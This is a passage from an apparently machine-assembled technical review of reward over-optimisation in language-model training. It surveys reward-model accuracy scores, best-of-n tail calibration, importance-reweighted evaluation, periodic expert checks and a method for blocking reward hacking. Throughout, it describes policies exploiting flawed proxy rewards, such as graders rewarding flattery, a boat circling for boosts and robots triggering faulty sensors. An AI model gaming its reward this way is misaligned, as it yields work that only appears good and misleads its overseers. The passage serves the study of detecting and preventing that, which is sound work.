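Under the plain gradient, the good answer has the second-highest proxy reward and gains probability first, so training stalls there. In the first row, the true reward climbs above 0.98 under the plain gradient before the exploit takes over, but never exceeds 0.605 under the tilt. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer delays the takeover about 17,000-fold under the plain gradient but only threefold under the tilt.

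The claim that rare errors are harmless holds for one kind of update and fails for another, and language model training matches neither exactly. Adam, GRPO's normalisation and parameters shared across prompts can all give a rare exploit more influence than it has in Shang and colleagues' theory. Whether rare errors are harmless in practice therefore depends on details of training that the theory leaves out.

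### Accuracy adjusted for harmless errors

Shang and colleagues turned their categories into a new score. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average proxy reward on that prompt:

adjusted accuracy = share of comparisons with R_proxy(x, y⁻) < max( R_proxy(x, y⁺), average proxy reward on x )

Estimating the average requires a few samples from the policy (ten per prompt in their experiments) but no new true labels. The adjustment changes nothing in the three-answer example because the exploit's proxy reward is far above the average.

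The experiment used four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 13 reward models, with three training runs for each pairing. The training method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the rank correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy measured on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

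The table uses published results to show what share of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the reward model with the highest score.

| Policy | Choosing by accuracy | Choosing by adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% |

The adjustment selects the best of the 13 for both Llama models and the eleventh-best for OLMo. On the larger Llama model, choosing by plain accuracy gives a gain of 0.278, slightly less than the average of 0.281 from choosing at random.

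Neither score helps much in predicting a large drop in the true reward. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an accuracy of 82.8% for all four policies. It produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models on OLMo, but it lowered the true reward on Qwen and on the smaller Llama model. The drop on that Llama model was 1.945, whereas every other reward model raised the true reward there by between 0.35 and 0.46. The seven reward models with lower accuracy all raised the true reward on every policy. Of the 52 combinations of reward model and policy, 50 ended in a gain, so always predicting a gain would have been right 96% of the time.

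Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to write the answers. This didn't consistently help, so errors on improbable answers are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts badly. They suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward, and that benchmarks don't cover enough of the prompts and answers that matter. The internlm result also suggests that a fixed set of comparisons, even one that uses the training prompts, can miss the answers that a policy moves towards during training.

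### Reward variance as a predictor of speed

Two proxies can rank every answer identically and still train a policy at very different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives the initial policy's answers nearly equal scores, both the proxy and the true reward rise slowly under the policy gradient. So a more accurate reward model isn't necessarily better to train on. How much the scores vary also depends on which answers a policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

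On each prompt, the magnitude of the covariance between the proxy and true rewards is at most the product of their standard deviations. The covariance estimate therefore implies that a tilt by a proxy with little variance cannot move the true reward quickly in either direction.

A developer can measure this variance without any true labels by scoring several of the policy's answers to each prompt. The variance doesn't predict whether the true reward will rise or fall, because a proxy that favours exploits can also have high variance. Many training methods rescale rewards, which removes differences due only to units. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch still leaves a weak signal if the scores vary mostly between prompts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each prompt, which removes much of this effect.

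Initial variance can also mislead about speed. In the example with the mediocre answer, the initial variance is 0.162 under the true reward and 0.010 under the wrong proxy, yet the wrong proxy reaches a true reward of 0.9 a hundred times sooner. This happens because, as Shang and colleagues point out, the variance under the true reward collapses during training. In the example, it is down to about 0.0003 when the best answer is at its rarest. Initial variance can therefore forecast speed for the early part of a run at most.

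### Tail calibration in best-of-n selection

In best-of-n with n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% by proxy score, so a reward model can do well on average over all comparisons even when the selected answers are bad. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, therefore look only at the top of the ranking. They start from the curve of average true reward at each percentile of the proxy score, which Khalaf and colleagues used to find the hacking threshold. They prove that the expected true reward under best-of-n, as a function of n, has no more turning points than this curve.

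The proxy's errors determine whether the curve turns down at the top. Suppose that the proxy is a bounded true reward plus independent noise. A very high score can then come from a good answer or a large error. If the noise is normally distributed, huge errors are rare enough that a higher score always points to a better answer, and more selection keeps helping. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, the benefit levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the expected true reward falls back to the policy's average. If bad answers have noisier scores than good ones, even normal noise can make best-of-n do worse than picking at random.

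Their test statistic, the tail excess, is the average true reward of the top-scored answers minus the average true reward of all answers. They calculated it for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using public data with 32 answers per prompt and counting the four highest-scored as the top. The tail excess was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. When used to pick the top-scored of n answers, one reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others reduced correctness at every n above 1 and ended between 7.6 and 17.1 points below random choice.

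When half of the data had a negative tail excess, Gui and colleagues used that half to choose a cap on n and tested the cap on the other half. In the six flagged combinations, the caps raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using n = 32. Gui and colleagues also tested how well tail excess identified the rare cases in which a cap helped. It ranked such a case above an ordinary one 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for plain ranking accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance.

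Accuracy was a much better predictor here than in Shang and colleagues' experiments, and much of the difference is due to the tasks. Best-of-n selects from a fixed pool of answers, and Gui and colleagues calculated accuracy on answers from the same kind of pool. Reinforcement learning moves the policy to answers that may not appear in the comparisons used to measure accuracy. The failures were also few and concentrated in one task, so the high percentages are based on only nine positive cases.

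More selection can lower the true reward even when the tail excess is positive. In the three-answer example, the top eighth of answers by proxy score has an average true reward of 0.82, well above the overall 0.54, because most of these answers are good. But the true reward of best-of-n peaks at 0.760 with n = 17 and falls to 0.708 by n = 32. The statistic detects a problem only when the top-scored answers are worse than average as a group, and here they are not. Looking at only the top 1% would reveal the exploit, but would need a much larger pool of labelled answers.

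Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top of the ranking, affecting only a fraction δ of answers, can change the expected true reward under best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. If the true reward runs from 0 to 1, a flaw in the top 0.01% therefore lowers its expected value by at most 0.0032 at n = 32, but could ruin the result at n = 10,000. For the same reason, a pool of labelled answers can't be used to certify values of n larger than the pool. The limit doesn't carry over to training, which can make the policy produce the flawed answers more often, so that δ doesn't stay fixed.

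## Measuring a trial update instead of predicting it

A developer can apply an update to a copy of the model, measure its effect, and throw the copy away if the true reward has fallen. True labels are the expensive part, but the developer can limit how many are needed by reusing labels from the old policy, labelling a small sample from the updated one, or replacing the expert's labels with an estimate that the system has already learned.

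### Reweighting old labels

Suppose an expert has labelled n outputs of the old policy. As in Price's equation, let w(y) be the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. Then

J_true(new) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i w(y_i) R_true(y_i)

This estimate is correct on average for an update of any size, provided that the old policy can produce every output that the new one can. For a small update, w − 1 is nearly the change in log-probability, so the estimated change in true reward is nearly the gradient estimate. Reweighting also includes the higher-order terms that the gradient estimate drops, and needs no more labels. The labelled outputs must not come from the batch that produced the update, since that would bring back the self-pair bias.

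Many applications divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this introduces a bias but can greatly reduce the variance. For large n, the variance of this version is approximately

(1/n) E_old[ w² (R_true − J_new)² ] = (1/n) E_new[ w (R_true − J_new)² ]

where J_new is the new policy's expected true reward. The two sides are equal because one factor of w turns an average over the old policy's outputs into an average over the new policy's. If w is unrelated to the squared deviation under the new policy, the average of the product is the product of the averages. The average of w under the new policy is E_old[w²], or 1 + χ², so the variance is (1 + χ²) Var_new(R_true)/n. Labels on m outputs of the new policy would give a variance of Var_new(R_true)/m. Setting the two equal gives the rule for effective sample size used earlier:

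m = n / (1 + χ²)

In the three-answer example, 1,000 old labels are worth about 987 new ones after a tilt with η = 1, compared with the 68 found earlier for η = 10.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace this rule to a 1992 technical report and criticise its assumptions. The formula gives the same answer for every quantity being estimated, although the same weights can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. In the example, the exploit has both the largest weight and a true reward far from the average. Without the assumption that weight is unrelated to this deviation, the 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 760 at η = 1 and 48 at η = 10.

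In practice, developers estimate the effective size from the sampled weights as (Σ w)²/Σ w², which can be far too high. If a sample of 100 outputs includes no exploit, this formula gives about 20 at η = 10, while the rule with the real χ² gives 7. A developer can detect the problem without any labels by checking the average weight, which should be 1. In this sample it is only 0.65, because about a third of the new policy's probability is on outputs that the sample lacks.

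### Old labels or new ones

The effective size applies to the new policy's reward, not to the change in reward. Reweighting has a further advantage for estimating the change, because the estimates before and after the update use the same outputs and much of the sampling noise cancels. The table gives the number of labels needed for the estimated change to be two standard errors from zero, assuming perfect labels.

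| η | Change in true reward | Old labels, reweighted | New labels, half from each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.011 | 92 | 3,900 |
| 5 | +0.059 | 310 | 245 |
| 15 | −0.224 | 360 | 37 |

Reweighting old outputs needs far fewer labels than sampling fresh ones when the update is small, but far more when it is large. Reweighting can also test any number of candidate updates with the same labels. As with the first-order estimates, small samples are risky because they can miss exploits entirely. A sample of 92 outputs has a 40% chance of containing none.

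### Long answers

For a language model, the weight of an answer is a product with one factor per token:

w(y) = Π_t π_new(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) / π_old(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that products of per-token ratios range too widely, and vary too much, to use directly in training. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that 1 + χ² multiplies across tokens when their ratios are independent, which is the same problem that weakened the correlation bound. For 1,000 labels on 1,000-token answers to keep an effective sample size of 100, the χ² of each token can be at most 0.0023.

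KL divergence gives a quick upper bound on the effective sample size. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) states that 1 + χ² is at least e^KL, so n reweighted labels have an effective sample size of at most n e^−KL. At a KL divergence of 5, that is at most 7 for 1,000 labels. Reweighting can therefore measure one or a few updates, but not a whole run.

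Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on real text from five language-model policies, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and GPT-5 as the expert. With the raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the reweighted estimates still picked the better of two policies only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Only 19% to 49% of the old answers were of a kind typical for the policies being tested, and smoothing did not add the missing outputs.

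Numerical errors also reduced the effective sample size. One of the five policies was a clone of the original, so every weight should have been 1, yet the effective sample size was 26%. These policies differed far more than a policy does before and after one update, so the experiment provides little evidence about small steps. The numerical problem does apply to small steps, however. Even Ye and Benton, who trained on fresh outputs throughout, corrected for small differences between the software that generated their stories and the software that trained the model.

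### Clipping and confidence bounds

The usual remedy for extreme weights is to cap them. In the three-answer example at η = 10, the exploit's weight is 35. Capping it at 10 raises the effective size of 1,000 labels from 68 to 178. But if one divides by the sum of the weights, the estimate converges to 0.722 instead of the correct 0.539. Because the cap removes most of the exploit's weight, the estimate shows a large gain where there is a very small loss.

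Training algorithms accept similar biases. *Policy Optimization Through Approximate Importance Sampling* (Tomczak, Kim and colleagues, 2019) points out that trust-region methods keep only the last factor of the product, which lowers the variance but makes the estimate wrong on average. This bias may be tolerable when choosing the next small step, but it defeats the purpose of measuring a trial update.

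Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to make capping safe. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, divide by n, and cap the product of weight and reward. Since no product is negative, the cap can only lower the estimate. Outputs that the old policy never produces can only lower it too. With Y_i = min(w_i R_i, c), the new policy's expected reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

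mean(Y) − √( 2 Var(Y) ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

A high cap makes the last term large, and a low cap reduces the mean. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap c using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest.

On a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the largest possible product was about 10^9.4, but the largest among 100,000 attempts was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The new bound guaranteed an average of at least 0.154, while an older inequality that depends on the largest possible value guaranteed only at least −5.8 million.

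Proving an improvement with high confidence still takes many labels. In a simulator fitted to a large company's website, a new advertising policy raised the click rate from 0.38% to 0.43%, and proving an improvement with 95% confidence took 2 million visits of 20 steps each. Clicks are free labels, but expert grades cost money. In the three-answer example at η = 1, certifying a gain with the bound takes about 5,700 labels if the old average is known, while 92 labels are enough to put the estimate two standard errors above zero. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) later derived a tighter bound for problems with a single action, which include those where the action is a whole answer.

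### A short run and a check

Ye and Benton measured the updated policy directly. In their experiments with rubrics and worked examples, they trained on the proxy for 50 updates, had the expert grade 100 outputs, and compared the average grade with the one from the previous check. They stopped and revised the proxy if the average had fallen by one standard deviation or more, and otherwise continued training.

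Suppose we look for a fall by comparing two averages of 100 labels each, and the scores of individual stories have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each average then has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between them has a standard error of 1.4. A measured fall must therefore reach 2.8 points to be two standard errors from zero. A true fall of 2.8 points would produce a measured fall that large only half the time, and a true fall of 4 points would do so about 80% of the time.

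The strictness of the stopping rule depends on which standard deviation it uses. With the standard deviation of single scores, the policy can lose up to 10 points between checks, about a quarter of the 39-point gain from direct training. With the standard deviation of the average score, it can lose only 1 point, but noise alone would trigger the rule at 24% of checks even if the true reward stayed constant.

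Either way, the check detects damage better than progress. At the average rate of direct training, 50 updates raise the score by 1.2 points, and confirming that gain would take about 540 labels per check. The check can also easily miss a slow decline. If the score drops by 1 point every 50 updates, each comparison has about a 10% chance of showing a fall of 2.8 points. A straight line fitted through four consecutive checks would show the decline at just over two standard errors, using labels the developer already has.

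Two changes would make the same 100 labels more informative. The first is to grade answers to the same 100 prompts at each check, whereas Ye and Benton chose outputs at random. If half of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts, this cuts the detectable fall from 2.8 to 2.0 points. The second is to use the proxy, which can help even when it is unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan fit a curve that converts proxy scores into expected true labels, apply it to many new outputs, and use a few true labels from the new policy to test whether the curve is still right on average. Adding the average error on those few outputs to the converted scores removes any bias. With a correlation of 0.65 between converted scores and true labels, the detectable fall would be about 2.1 points instead of 2.8. The benefit shrinks as over-optimisation lowers the correlation.

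Measuring the advantage correlation takes many more labels than a check. Ye and Benton used 800 for stories (16 answers to each of 50 prompts) and 960 for plans. Over a run of 1,600 updates, a 100-label check every 50 updates takes 3,200 labels, while measuring the story correlation equally often would take 25,600. Direct training used up to about 100,000. However, the correlation can be used to compare candidate grading prompts without training on each one. Ye and Benton scored 20 candidates on the same 800 labelled stories, whereas a check requires a separate training run for each.

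Checks also can't make a poor proxy useful. Ye and Benton trained on the unimproved proxy, checked every 50 to 100 updates, and kept the last policy before the expert's score fell. On the stories, this achieved 8% of the gain from direct training, or about 3 points. On the plans, it achieved 39%. Revising the proxy's rubric after each stop raised the story result to 35% and took roughly 3,000 labels in all.

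### Simulating the update with and without an experience

The third approach uses no expert during training. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, describe a method that checks each new experience before the agent learns from it, in order to block reward hacking. An experience consists of a state, an action, the proxy reward and the next state. The agent also has a reward model R̂, which predicts the reward of an action, and a value function Q̂, which predicts the total reward from then on. The method works as follows:

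1. If the proxy reward is close to R̂'s prediction, the agent stores the experience without a check.
2. Otherwise, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without.
3. Each copy acts for n steps from the same starting states, and the method scores it by

   Ĝ = Σ_{t<n} γ^t R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ^n Q̂(s_n, a_n)

   with R̂ and Q̂ fixed at their current values.
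4. The agent stores the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the experience and the environment resets.

If the score is within ε of the expected true return for both copies, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. It may accept experiences that cause smaller losses, because the two scores can be off by ε in opposite directions. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so small losses can still add up over many decisions.

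The copies have to train for a long time, typically 5,000 updates in the grid games. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single gradient step, the check didn't reliably prevent hacking. One step hardly changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour does change, the value function and reward model already favour the exploit. Any test of one update at a time could have the same weakness if it relies on an estimate that learns from the proxy during training.

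They tested the method on four grid games and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. In one game, a button gives a large false reward for moving a box the wrong way. In another, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. One robot arm can get 50 points by holding its tip in a particular spot, and two walking robots can trigger faulty sensors that inflate their rewards. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to hack their rewards, while agents trained with the check did about as well as those trained on the true reward. The check made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the three robots.

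No expert graded anything during these runs, but the method depends on initial training with few or no false rewards. For the grid games, Opryshko and colleagues trained the first reward model in versions without the exploit, which requires knowing what the exploit is. For the robots, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggers the false rewards. In the box game, the method gave no protection without this initial training, but 300 steps were enough on every seed.

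Another of their experiments suggests that most of the benefit comes from the clean reward model. When they froze it after the initial training, removed the check and trained agents on its predictions, the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check was clearly needed in a game where a supervisor is sometimes absent, because true performance collapsed on nine of ten seeds without it. But in the same game, drawing ten supervisors instead of one made the check less consistent, so a harmless change in appearance can disrupt the estimate. The tomato game also required a simulator that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

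If the reward model already gives high reward to an exploit, the method will accept experiences that lead to more of it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a racing game in which a boat circles to collect boosts instead of finishing the course. So the method does little against a language-model grader that has rewarded flattery from the beginning. They didn't test it on language models, where two long training runs for each suspicious answer would take a lot of compute.

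### When measurement comes too late

Ye and Benton check for over-optimisation because they found it difficult to reverse. When the true reward falls, their protocol uses the current policy's outputs to improve the proxy, but by then the proxy is harder to improve. After 350 updates, the proxy generally agreed with the expert less than it had at the start, even with grading prompts written using new expert feedback.

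Saving the parameters at every check solves part of this problem, because a developer can then return to the last good policy and lose at most 50 updates. The labels from the failed stretch are still useful for improving the proxy, as Ye and Benton showed when they retrained the original model.

A saved copy helps only if the check detects the problem. A sudden collapse is obvious. In one story run, the expert's score dropped sharply around update 700, when the stories became extremely long and began to switch languages. A growing exploit is harder to see in an average. In the three-answer example, if the exploit gradually replaces the plain answer, the average grade falls by two standard errors between two checks of 100 labels each only once the exploit makes up about 12% of answers. An expert who reads the 100 answers in one check has a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once when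 it makes up 3% of answers. The expert's comments can therefore give an earlier warning than the average grade.

Reverting a trial update can't undo harm caused by the trial itself. Thomas and colleagues had such cases in mind, including automatic dosing of anaesthetics, where testing a bad policy could injure patients. The developer then has to judge the new policy using data from the old one, and the number of labels needed soon becomes impractical as the policies differ more.
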